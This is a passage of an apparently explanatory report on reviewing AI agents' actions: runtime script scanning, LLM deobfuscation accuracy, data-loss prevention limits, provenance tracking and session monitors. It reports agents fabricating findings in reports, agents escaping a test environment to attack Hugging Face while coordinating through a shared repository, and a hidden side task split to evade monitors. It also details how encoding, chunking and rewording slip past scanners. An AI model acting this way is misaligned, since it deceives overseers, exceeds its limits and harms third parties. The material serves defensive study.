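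### Inspecting a script as it runs

According to Cisco Talos' *JavaScript obfuscation from party trick to phishing kit*, reading heavily obfuscated JavaScript eventually stops being enough because its real behaviour appears only at runtime. The program that runs a script eventually needs ordinary code, however many layers of obfuscation the script has. Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) lets software inspect the script at that point.

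When a script has unpacked itself and is ready to run, the application running it can send the code to the computer's antivirus engine, which returns a verdict to allow or deny it. *Defensive Technology* (text/plain, 2024) lists PowerShell, Windows' main scripting tool, among the programs that do this on an ordinary Windows machine.

Microsoft demonstrates the method with a harmless test script disguised by a simple cipher. Someone types the script at the command line, so there is no file to scan. Windows Defender detects it with the standard signature for the plain version, because the script has already decoded itself by the time Defender scans it.

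Office uses a variation of this for macros, the small programs inside documents. It records a macro's calls to Windows and pauses the macro when it makes a high-risk call. The antivirus engine then checks the record, and Office closes the session if the engine flags the macro as malicious. The record shows what the macro has been doing, which its text alone might not reveal.

Microsoft says that AMSI doesn't currently support Python or Perl, so it wouldn't inspect the earlier `python fetch_joke.py`. The scan also happens after the approver has said yes. It can block the action, but it doesn't help the approver decide unless the agent's application pauses, shows the unpacked code and asks again. The engine still has to recognise the plain code as dangerous, which is unlikely if the problem is an ordinary command aimed at a colleague's job.

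With script-block logging switched on, PowerShell also writes the content of every script block it processes to the Windows event log, as event 4104. Investigators can then read what ran, even if the approver saw only an encoded version. Logging doesn't stop the code from running. It may also capture passwords that a script used, so Microsoft recommends encrypting the log and keeping the private key on another machine.

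### Language models as decoders

Language models can explain code that defeats fixed rules, but their explanations may be wrong. There is little reason to take that risk with simple encodings. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) put an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, into 336 JavaScript programs. They made twelve disguised versions of each and asked five models, mostly from 2024, whether the code contained an address.

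Four of the models reported an address almost every time when the code was plain, encoded in base64 or obfuscated. They almost never reported one when the address was encrypted, even though the key and the decryption routine were in the same file. The models had to answer directly in a fixed format, and a model with access to a command line might have done much better by running the routine.

The models also rarely indicated that they couldn't read the encrypted versions. Gemini and Grok never answered "don't know", and Claude did so in only 94 of more than 4,000 queries. Mostly they answered that there was no address, although every file contained one. An approval system that relied on those answers would pass unreadable content without flagging it.

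Gemini was also wrong about 12% of the time when it did report an address. It reported one in 38.5% of queries, almost exactly the share of unencrypted versions (5 of 13), so most of its wrong answers probably came from content it should have been able to read. One invented address appeared 206 times in the study. Morales and colleagues suggest that models fall back on it when they can't decode something, but that probably doesn't explain most of Gemini's errors. The address is of a kind used only inside private networks, so an approver might take it for a company's own machine and be reassured.

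Newer models can often restore obfuscated source code. Mohseni and colleagues obfuscated 12 C programs, removed names that hinted at what the code did, and asked five models to restore them. With step-by-step guidance, GPT-5 scored at least 99.6% for recovering the programs' structure and 98% for matching their output. Without guidance, it scored between 81% and 87% for structure. The programs were well-known algorithms such as merge sort and binary search, which a model may recognise from fragments. On the three most complex programs, the guided model's output score fell below 80% when the researchers added 40 false branches.

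The most dangerous mistakes in that study were rewrites that looked correct. One function was supposed to measure the height of a tree of data by taking the taller of its two branches. A model rewrote it as short, readable code that compiled but added the two heights together instead. An approver who sees only a rewrite like this is reviewing different code from the code that will run.

Misleading names can also survive deobfuscation. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found them in Claude Opus 4.6's reconstructed code in every baseline run, often next to a comment that described the code correctly. Conventional tools handle fewer kinds of obfuscation, but in *JsDeObsBench* (2025) they consistently produced valid JavaScript, while language models did so less reliably.

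Compiled code is even harder to recover. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, the best reasoning model scored about 63% for preserving a program's meaning under the heaviest combination of obfuscation techniques. This score measures similarity to the original program, not the share of programs recovered correctly. Under some individual techniques, several models' rewrites scored lower than the obfuscated code they started with, so an approver would have been better off without those rewrites.

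### Models that investigate compiled programs

Models do better when they can use analysis tools and decide what to look at next. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small compiled programs that 48 people had already analysed. GPT-5.5 Pro's average scores for understanding the two programs were 6.8 and 6.0 out of 7, compared with 6.7 and 5.5 for the ten best-performing people on each. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 also matched the top group. The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top group took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

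The weaker models sometimes barely investigated. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made no more than two useful tool calls and still wrote a full report with invented findings. An approver who received only the report would have had no sign of this, so the software should also show which parts of the program the model examined.

Larger programs may not fit within the amount of text a model can process at once. Doria and colleagues converted 4,000 real programs into more readable code and found that between 1.9% and 39.1% of them, depending on the type, exceeded a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The review *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) cites a study of 104 programs in which each model used 100 to 500 million tokens, or roughly one to five million per program, which is a lot to process for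 a single approval.

Extra time often doesn't help. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 puzzles that require finding a secret text by working out how a program behaves. The best model solved 62% overall and 48% of the harder set under standard instructions. Bigger budgets or instructions to keep trying fixed only 10% to 15% of the failures they targeted. Of the successful runs, 70% finished within two minutes and 85% within five. If those times held for approvals, a five-minute limit would lose about one success in seven and avoid many long runs that fail.

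These puzzles specify what to look for, whereas an approver has to work out whether a program contains anything harmful at all. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the approver's task in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. They planted backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to take control, in compiled network software and made little effort to disguise them. The best model located the backdoor in 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time.

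In one failed task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran system commands, but assumed this was a normal feature of the program and didn't check where the commands came from. A decoder couldn't have corrected this mistake, because the model had already found the relevant code.

False alarms may be easier to reduce than misses. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a later version of the results, reports that one setting of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors without flagging any clean program, while the best detection rate was still 49%. The benchmark has only 33 tasks in total, so flagging none of its clean programs isn't strong evidence of a very low false alarm rate. All the models tested now have successors, which probably do better.

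Even an unreliable model can find things that other tools miss. The file-scanning service VirusTotal ran its AI analysis on 9,981 new Apple programs on one day in October 2025. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that the analysis found several pieces of malware that no antivirus engine had detected and helped identify 30 of the engines' false alarms. Nobody knows how many of the rest were malicious, so the results support using a model's warnings but not treating a program as safe when the model finds nothing.

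## What data-loss prevention catches and misses

An approver who reads every word of an outgoing file may still not know whether any of it is confidential. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing data and blocks what looks confidential. It unpacks and decodes what it can, then compares the result with the company's rules about what must not leave. Companies bought DLP mainly to stop employees from sending the wrong file to the wrong place, but it can also check an agent's emails and uploads.

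### Five ways to recognise confidential data

The simplest method looks for a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row for a payment card. Plenty of order and tracking numbers also have sixteen digits, so most products also check the digits themselves, according to *Does your DLP actually work?*, a guide from the testing site DLPTest.com. For cards, this is the Luhn check. Counting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. Payment companies publish 5555 5555 5555 4444 for testing, and the check on it goes like this:

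```
Digits            5  5  5  5  5  5  5  5  5  5  5  5  4  4  4  4
Double alternate 10  5 10  5 10  5 10  5 10  5 10  5  8  4  8  4
Subtract 9        1  5  1  5  1  5  1  5  1  5  1  5  8  4  8  4
```

The last row adds up to 60, so the number passes. If the final digit were 5, the total would be 61 and the number would fail. Any other single wrong digit would also make it fail. But one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes too. A company with a million sixteen-digit order numbers could have about 100,000 that look like valid cards, so products also check whether the first digits belong to a real card issuer.

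Pattern matching is prone to false alarms because it doesn't account for meaning. In *AskWearables* (2026), a study of agents that handle fitness tracker data, the first pattern-based leak detector found 96% of the leaks in a hand-labelled sample, but a third of its alarms were false. In one case it flagged the 54 in "6 h 54 min" as a resting heart rate.

Exact data matching reduces false alarms by looking for the company's actual records. The company supplies a table of customers, for example, and the software stores a hash of each value, which is a fixed-length code that is always the same for the same value. The scanner hashes the words and numbers in an outgoing message and looks for matching codes, so it doesn't need a readable copy of the customer list. The security vendor Netskope uses a standard hash called SHA-256, and Microsoft's version can cover 100 million rows.

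A common surname alone would match constantly, so a rule normally requires several values from the same record. Trellix's *Exact data matching* describes rules of the form "at least X of Y values, in any order, within Z characters". Each value must match exactly, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. Trellix's method also doesn't work in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

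Document fingerprints cover text that doesn't fit in a table, such as contracts and patent applications. The software records a document's word patterns and looks for full or partial copies. Microsoft warns that even upgrading a document to a newer file format can prevent a 100% match. Accepting partial matches allows for such changes.

A trained classifier learns from examples what a payroll report or a legal contract usually looks like, so it can recognise a contract that nobody has fingerprinted. It has less evidence to use when a single salary appears in a friendly email. The last method, optical character recognition (OCR), extracts the text from screenshots, scanned forms and photographs so that the other methods can check it.

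| Method | Changes it usually tolerates | Changes that usually defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern with a checksum | New text around the value | Writing the value in another form |
| Exact matching | Reordering, new text around the values | Altering the values |
| Partial fingerprint | Small edits, long excerpts | Rewriting, short excerpts |
| Trained classifier | New wording in a familiar kind of document | Moving the facts into an unfamiliar kind of document |
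| Text recognition in images | Turning text into a picture | A picture too poor to read |

Encryption defeats all five, and so does any encoding that the software doesn't undo first.

### Where the inspection happens

DLP software on a laptop can check a file before the browser encrypts it. It can also cover USB drives, printing and the clipboard, which a network scanner can't inspect. *Does your DLP actually work?* warns that the Mac version of a vendor's DLP software usually monitors only some of the channels its Windows version does.

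A network scanner inspects traffic leaving the company. Most web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption used for addresses that start with https. A scanner that only observes this traffic can detect its destination and approximate size but can't read its contents. Many companies therefore route their traffic through a gateway that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts it before sending it on.

A scanner inside a cloud service, such as a shared drive, does not need to decrypt TLS traffic because the service already holds the file in readable form. However, these scanners often check stored files periodically, so they may find a confidential document only after an agent has shared it.

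Decrypting TLS removes only the encryption added for transmission, so a file that was encrypted before it was sent is still encrypted when the gateway inspects it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Loss Prevention* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, therefore limits several of its recommendations to unencrypted data.

The checks that apply to an agent also depend on where it runs. An agent on an employee's laptop may be subject to all three. If the agent runs on its maker's servers and sends a file directly to another online service, the file never passes through the laptop or the company's network. The company then has to rely on whatever inspection those services offer.

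### How much of a file the software reads

Vendors publish limits on the size and number of files their products inspect. The figures below come from Google's *View DLP content and rule size limits*, Palo Alto Networks' *Archive file classification*, Broadcom's *Maximum Size for File Processing in DLP*, Skyhigh Security's *DLP File Processing*, Check Point's *DLP Inspection* and Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*.

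| Maker and product | Published limit |
|---|---|
| Google, Chrome browser | Files up to 50 MB; the first 10 MB of extracted text; 1,000 files in a ZIP archive |
| Palo Alto Networks, software on the device | Archives nested up to 50 levels deep |
| Broadcom, software on the device | Files up to 30 MB by default |
| Skyhigh Security, cloud applications | Files up to 50 MB, or 250 MB on a higher plan; keywords and data identifiers in the first 30 MB only |
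| Check Point, email | Messages, attachments and files under 10 MB, with occasional exceptions for archives |
| Microsoft, document fingerprints | Files up to 4 MB |

These limits are large enough for ordinary documents. Ten megabytes of plain English is more than a million and a half words. A stolen customer list would probably trigger a rule within its first few rows, but a single password near the end of a very long log is easier to miss.

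The products handle unread content differently. Broadcom's software ignores files above the size limit and cuts off the text if a smaller file produces too much. Forcepoint's *File Size Limits* says that for some files above 100 MB, the software checks only the name, the size and a fingerprint of the first and last 5 MB. Chrome lets administrators choose whether to allow or block files that are too large or have a password.

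Palo Alto Networks' software skips any file in an archive that it can't classify, and the skipped file doesn't affect the verdict. An archive of nine harmless documents and one unreadable file therefore gets the same verdict as an archive of ten harmless documents. If an approver sees only that verdict, the unreadable file can pass without the approver knowing it was skipped. If the scan times out, the software enforces its rules on what it has read and otherwise applies a default action chosen by the company.

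Whether a file gets scanned depends on its type as much as its size. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention* (2024) announced scanning for more than 100 file types on Windows, including files embedded in other files. For types it can't scan, Microsoft's *Endpoint Data Loss Protection (DLP)* (2025) introduced a separate blanket rule that administrators have to switch on. For an approval system, this rule is better than letting unreadable files through by default, because the company decides how to handle them.

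### Signs that someone is encoding or dividing data

Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour around a transfer, even if they can't recognise the data. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue names techniques to look for. Its *Data Encoding* (2017) entry covers attackers who encode the traffic between a compromised machine and whoever controls it. Its *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) entry covers attackers who send stolen data in small pieces to stay below the thresholds that trigger alerts, and lists 21 groups, campaigns and tools that have done so. A scanner that checks each piece separately may never have a whole record to match.

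MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Data Encoding in C2 Channels* (2025) recommends watching for encoded data sent by programs that don't normally send it, and for an encoding tool followed shortly by an upload. Defenders set the time window, an entropy threshold, and a list of programs they expect to send data. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025) recommends looking for repeated transfers of nearly equal size at regular intervals. One of its examples treats sizes within 5% of each other as equal.

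These detections depend on knowing what normal activity looks like, which is harder with a coding agent. An agent that packages software for release compresses files and uploads them moments later, the same sequence the first strategy detects. Measuring entropy doesn't solve this, since compressed and encrypted data can score the same. A company can exempt the agent's usual programs to avoid constant alarms, but then the detection no longer covers a hijacked agent that uses them.

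### Few products have published detection rates

Few independent tests report how much DLP products catch. In *DLP Review* (2026), Hafa tried six products over a month and compared their features, but he reported no detection or false alarm rates. His findings are still a useful warning about default settings. Teramind's classification couldn't tell confidential data from other data, and Acronis's product blocked confidential files from going to cloud storage but didn't block confidential emails. Trellix's product could read scanned documents when searching stored files but not when blocking uploads. The review appears on AIMultiple, which lists some vendors more prominently because they are its customers.

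*Does your DLP actually work?* suggests that a mature system should catch more than 80% of violations of its most important rules, with fewer than 10% false positives. These are rules of thumb, and the second is ambiguous. A 10% false-positive rate could mean that one in ten alarms is wrong, which is good performance, or that the system stops one in ten harmless transfers, which few companies would tolerate for long.

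The most useful measured rates come from a research detector, not a commercial product. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave agents tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, along with private data that the tasks mostly didn't require. It then compared ways of finding leaks in 1,000 labelled excerpts from the agents' messages and outputs.

| Detector | Leaks found | False alarms |
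|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The patterns included a Luhn check for card numbers and the standard formats for US social security numbers and medical diagnosis codes. Adding all of them to a search for planted markers, which real records don't contain, raised the detection rate by only ten percentage points.

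Some of the private facts never had a fixed format, so the 18% reflects the choice of data as well as the agents' rewording. Pattern matching would probably work much better for a company worried only about card numbers. The false alarm rates are also less precise than they look. Combining three detectors should never produce fewer false alarms than using one alone, and elsewhere El Yagoubi and colleagues give 4.8% for the judge alone. The judge was a small model by current standards, so a newer one might do better. But no plausible correction would close the gap between 18% and 93%.

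### When an agent rewords the data

An agent summarises and rewrites as part of its normal work, so it can leak confidential information without using any of the original wording. People also paraphrase, but they usually leak a file by sending the file itself.

Suppose a patient's record contains the diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes, and an agent arranging a work lunch writes to the caterer, "She needs to eat at one o'clock sharp because of her blood sugar." The message discloses a medical condition, but it contains no code, record number or sentence from the file for a pattern or exact-match rule to find. A language model might recognise the disclosure, but it would also need information about whether the patient had agreed to tell the caterer.

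Summaries also evade fingerprinting because they are short. A rule that blocks emails containing more than 30% of a 10,000-word contract can't catch a 400-word summary, because even a summary copied word for word from the contract would contain at most 4% of it. Lowering the threshold would catch a summary with copied wording, but it would also block ordinary emails that quote a clause or two.

This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks, such as onboarding a new employee and handling refunds. None of the agents completed every task correctly while handling all the data safely. They often finished the task but read more data than they needed or shared information with the wrong person. The team, from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes,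 used language models to judge the results because fixed patterns can miss reworded information. To check for credentials in an email, the judge examined the arguments of the call that sent it, not the agent's account of what it had done.

Some of these failures depend entirely on the recipient. A delivery schedule may be routine in a message to a colleague but confidential in one to a competing supplier. DLP rules can distinguish internal from external addresses, but they can't cover every relationship a company has.

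A scanner at the company's boundary also misses messages between agents. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests of systems with several agents, 68.8% of runs leaked private data in these messages, compared with 27.2% in the final output. The tests used models from 2024 and a strict definition of a leak, which includes sharing unnecessary data within the same system. But an agent that receives private data might later send it elsewhere, and an approver who saw only the final output wouldn't know the agent had it.

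Agents also send data through tools they have permission to use. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on high-performance computers, argues that ordinary DLP doesn't suit a hijacked agent that sends data through a legitimate encrypted service. It proposes checking instead whether the agent should have read the file or contacted the service at all. This is a better check, but it requires knowing what the user wanted, which Claude Code's classifier often got wrong in Ji and colleagues' tests.

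Neelakrishnan (2026) adds in *Why Your DLP Policies Fall Short* that many DLP systems learn each user's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. An agent may read thousands of documents in a burst as part of its job, so unusual volume is a poor warning sign. She bases this on her professional experience in enterprise data security and gives no measurements. She also reports that vendors have begun to build DLP for agents. Any vendor's claim that these products understand meaning remains unverified until someone tests the products on reworded data and publishes both rates.

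### What a clean scan tells an approver

A clean scan means the software found no match for its rules in the parts it could read. The lower the software's miss rate for the kind of data involved, the more a clean scan should reassure an approver.

Suppose the 10,000 actions in the earlier example are all outgoing messages, and ten of them, or one in 1,000, leak confidential information. A scanner with AgentLeak's rates for markers and patterns would catch about two of the ten leaks and wrongly flag about 20 harmless messages. About one in 1,200 of the messages that passed would still be a leak, so the approver would learn almost nothing from a clean result. With the language model's rates, the figure would be about one in 13,000, but the scanner would wrongly flag about 620 harmless messages.

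Those figures wouldn't apply to an attacker who chose a form of the data that the scanner was likely to miss. A clean result would then give no reassurance, because the attacker would have designed the message to pass the scan.

"No confidential data found" is therefore too broad a statement for an approval prompt. "No card numbers or customer records found; two of eleven files could not be read" would be more accurate, and would let the approver ask about the unread files. The approver still has to decide whether this recipient should have the information. Knowing which records the agent read before it wrote the message helps, since the source may be confidential even if nothing in the wording shows it.

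## Actions split across several calls

An approver can judge every call correctly and still allow harm, because the harm may depend on how the calls combine. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) compares two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the user's inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the payment goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. The two payment requests look alike, and an approver can tell them apart only by knowing where the account number came from.

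Sometimes the danger comes from a combination of ordinary steps. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent that reads customer emails, which its task arguably requires, and then sends a message containing the raw customer data. Each action would probably pass a check on its own, although together they leak data.

### Limits on a session and a destination

In the simplest case, the harm comes from the total across all the calls. Suppose a company blocks any upload larger than 10 KB. An agent that makes 200 uploads of 10 KB each never breaks the rule, but it sends 2 MB, which is more than 300,000 words of plain text. To prevent this, the company has to limit the total uploaded per session.

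It also needs a limit for each destination that applies across sessions and agents. Otherwise the count resets with each new session, and ten agents sending to the same address get ten allowances. A destination limit isn't enough by itself either, because one agent may send data to several places.

Neither limit helps much with small secrets. A password is perhaps 20 bytes, and no company could set its limit that low and still get work done. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 480 runs with a small model, in which splitting the data across requests lowered the measured leak per request from 0.967 to 0.263. Splitting also made the transfer less reliable, which accounts for part of the drop. Lan and colleagues recommend limits on each session, checks that compare requests with one another, and tracking where data came from. They don't think people should approve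 every request, partly because users usually can't tell whether a request described as a connection check is genuine.

### Rules that join events

Security teams already use software that checks for suspicious sequences of events. Elastic's security monitoring software, for example, has a rule called *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*. It raises a medium-severity alert when an AI application, such as Claude or Codex, starts a program that encodes, compresses or splits data, and that same program tries to connect to an outside address within 30 seconds.

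Elastic says that legitimate AI workflows rarely encode data before using the network. This is doubtful for coding agents, which routinely compress and upload software releases. Elastic lists two likely sources of false alarms: data-processing work that encodes data before sending it, and developers who encode files before uploading them as training data. It gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. These details are from version 1 of the rule, whose documentation Elastic no longer updates.

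The rule would help an approver little in any case. It runs every five minutes, so the alert usually arrives after the connection. It also requires both events to come from one process within a short time, so it can't track data that is stored in a file between two calls.

Kekatos and colleagues tested more general rules about the order of calls. One of them covers destructive actions such as deletions:

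```
destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)
```

The diamond means "at some earlier point", so an agent breaks the rule if it takes a destructive action `a` that nobody approved beforehand. Four similar rules cover turning off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing device settings. The researchers ran checking software over recorded sessions, without running any agents. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls led up to a harmful one, and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs from a different benchmark.

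That false alarm rate is too high for blocking actions automatically, largely because the recordings contained almost no approvals. In practice, the rules flagged payments, emails and deletions regardless of what came before them, and did about as well as a list of risky verbs would have.

### Tracking where data came from

For the banking agent, the researchers wrote a rule that uses the history better:

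```
transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)
```

Under this new rule, a payment to `p` is acceptable only if `p` appeared earlier as a party in the account's own data. The rule lowered false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also lowered the share of successful attacks detected from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs. In a larger set of 700 from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms.

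A check like this depends on a record that attackers may be able to write to. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line of text that made an attacker's account look like a known payee in 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the change didn't affect detection or false alarms. An attacker who controlled the lookup service could still get past the new rule.

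This is a form of provenance tracking, which keeps a record of where data came from as it passes through each later step. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods for agents, traces the idea to 1970s research on information flow. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) apply it inside the operating system with a program called Argus, described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*.

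When one of the agent's processes opens a sensitive file, such as a store of passwords or keys, Argus labels that process. It also labels any file the process then writes and any process that later reads that file. Suppose a hijacked agent reads a key, puts it in an archive and uploads the archive to a site the company allows. Each step would be allowed on its own. But the upload carries the label, so Argus pauses it before any data leaves, and a language model decides whether it fits what the user asked for.

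The label follows the path the data took and doesn't depend on its content, so compressing, encoding or encrypting the file doesn't remove the label. This is a big advantage over the scanners and decoders described earlier, which have to read the data to recognise it. An approver could learn that an archive contains material from the password store even if nobody can open the archive.

However, the label also spreads to harmless data. An agent reads the output of its own commands, so once a command has opened a sensitive file, Argus labels the agent and everything it runs for the rest of the session. Every later transfer to a destination the user didn't name needs the language model's approval, even if the transfer has nothing to do with the sensitive file.

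In Kashyap and colleagues' tests on four models, attackers failed in an average of 74.1% of scenarios with Argus running. A scenario counted as a failure only if all five attempts failed, which is a strict standard. But the average includes attacks that would have failed without Argus, as about 92% did against Claude Opus 4.7. The effect is clearer with GPT-5.1, where Argus cut the attackers' success rate from 97.3% to 38.9%. Argus has other defences besides provenance tracking, and the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from each. In 43 harmless runs per model, Argus raised no false alarms for two models but raised them in 27.9% of runs for GLM-5.2.

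Argus also assumes that all the work on a task happens in processes started by one agent on one machine. Data that an agent saves today and uses next week needs a label that outlasts those processes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a confidential financial forecast in its long-term memory on the first day. On the fourth day, in a new session, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent includes the forecast. Nothing in the second session shows that the figures were confidential. The paper's program, NeuroTaint, saves the label with the forecast and restores it when the agent retrieves the forecast.

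NeuroTaint can also follow data that an agent has reworded, by comparing the meaning of the output with that of the source. If an outside text may have influenced the agent's action without being copied, it replaces the text with something neutral and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action. On 400 scenarios written by the same team, 92.1% of its alarms were correct and it found 93.5% of the flows it was looking for. But NeuroTaint analyses a session after it has ended, so these results show what an investigator could learn later, whereas an approver would need the answer while the call was waiting.

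### Monitors that read the whole session

Rules and labels cover only the sequences and sources that someone anticipated. A language model that reads the whole session might detect others. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most guardrails in production still judge calls one at a time, although some approvers, including Claude Code's classifier, get part of the history.

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a monitor for users who split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The user's own approval is no protection, because the user is the attacker. After each message, the monitor rereads the conversation and scores how likely the tasks together are to serve a harmful purpose. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this design against two alternatives in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. All the monitors used the same model, and each was allowed to flag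 at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests caught | Split requests first flagged at the right time | Prompt injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall purpose | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable setting |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |

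A monitor's flag is on time if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than when the agent completes the harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues tuned each monitor's sensitivity separately for the timing column, so the columns don't all reflect the same setting.

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped the monitors catch split requests. But the monitor that judged the overall purpose performed close to chance on prompt injection, and at its strictest setting it flagged 63% of harmless conversations. It also had the worst timing, mostly because it raised the alarm too early. An early alarm is better for an approver than a late one, since the data hasn't left yet, but it can also lead the approver to stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. With most of the models tested, even the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which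 the agent refused at the first harmful step.

The monitor performed best when it saw the full history but was asked only about the current action. This is also a sensible way to brief a human approver, who decides on one call but needs to know what led up to it. The exact figures may not carry over to real work, because a single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tool calls.

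Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough to catch a task split across several calls. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task across several proposed code changes. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. SafetyDrift also keeps a running estimate of the chance that a session will end in a violation. It models the session as a series of moves between states, one of which is a violation, and bases the estimate on earlier sessions. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. These figures probably overstate its performance, because every agent in the experiments eventually committed a violation if left unsupervised, which is not the case in ordinary office work.

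### What a longer memory costs

The first difficulty is the amount of text a monitor has to read. According to AgentTrust, a typical Claude Code session grows to 100,000 tokens or more. If a session has 200 calls and each adds 500 tokens, a monitor that reads only the new part each time processes 100,000 tokens in total. One that rereads everything at each call processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 10 million, a hundred times as many. AgentTrust greatly reduces this amount by storing earlier judgments and concentrating on what has changed, but a monitor that relies on old judgments may not notice when a new call makes an earlier, harmless-looking one matter.

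More history also means more chances for innocent events to look connected. It's easy to misjudge how serious this is because some false alarm rates are per call and others are per session. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. If those errors were independent, a session of 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). A monitor that wrongly stops one session in ten could therefore interrupt people less often over a long session, even though its error rate looks much higher.

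Keeping the history together is hardest when the work involves several agents. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had separate tasks, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared repository meant to supply software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes agents on separate tasks working together through shared infrastructure.

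Each transcript covered a single agent's run, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, needed the messages as well as about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what had happened. There was so much material that its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Reviewing single calls would still have helped. OpenAI found in early experiments that its automatic reviewer, which wasn't running during the test, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. But a reviewer can't determine from one run how many other agents are involved.

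A company that wants to catch actions split across several calls needs a record that covers everything its agents can write to and read from, including package stores, shared folders and long-term memory. The record would hold a lot of sensitive information, so the company would have to protect it and decide how long to keep it.

### Approving a plan, a summary or each call

If harm can come from the sequence of calls, approving the sequence as a whole may be better. An approver could review a plan before the work starts or a summary of the session near the end. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that compares these with call-by-call approval on the same tasks, so the evidence for each is indirect.

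People engage with plans, and Claude Code's users reject them far more often than they reject single commands. A plan is the best place to spot a bad combination of actions, such as reading customer records and then emailing an outside company. But a plan can't include what the agent hasn't found out yet. If the task is to pay this month's invoices, the plan can't list the account numbers until the agent has opened the invoices, which is also when it might read an attacker's instructions.

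Approving a plan does little good if the agent can later depart from it, but holding the agent to the plan can reduce the number of tasks it completes. Kashyap and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that makes an agent write a structured plan and checks each tool call against fixed rules. With GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks, but the agent completed only 77.0% of its tasks, compared with 98.4% without any defence. CaMeL is a rival to their own system, so their setup may not have shown it at its best. Still, some drop in completed tasks makes sense, because rules strict enough to stop unplanned actions will also stop some sensible changes of plan.

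A session summary can include everything the agent did, with totals and destinations, but the reviewer sees it only after those actions have happened. Someone who learns from a summary that 2 MB of customer data went to an unknown address can't get the data back. Summaries work best just before a step that makes earlier work take effect, such as merging a set of code changes or sending a batch of payments. The software should also build the summary from the recorded calls, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out, just as it can in the description shown above a single command.

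Of the three, only call-by-call approval lets the approver know the exact action while there is still time to stop it. But it produces the most prompts and, unless the software adds some history, shows the least context.

These methods work better together. The approver could accept a plan that limits which folders the agent may read during the session, where it may send data and how much. Software would then track the session's calls against those limits and request approval again only when a call would exceed them or couldn't be undone. That prompt should include the relevant history, for example "Upload 41 to this address; 400 KB already sent; this archive contains data from the customer table". The approver could then refuse because of the total or the source, even if the upload looked no different from the first.

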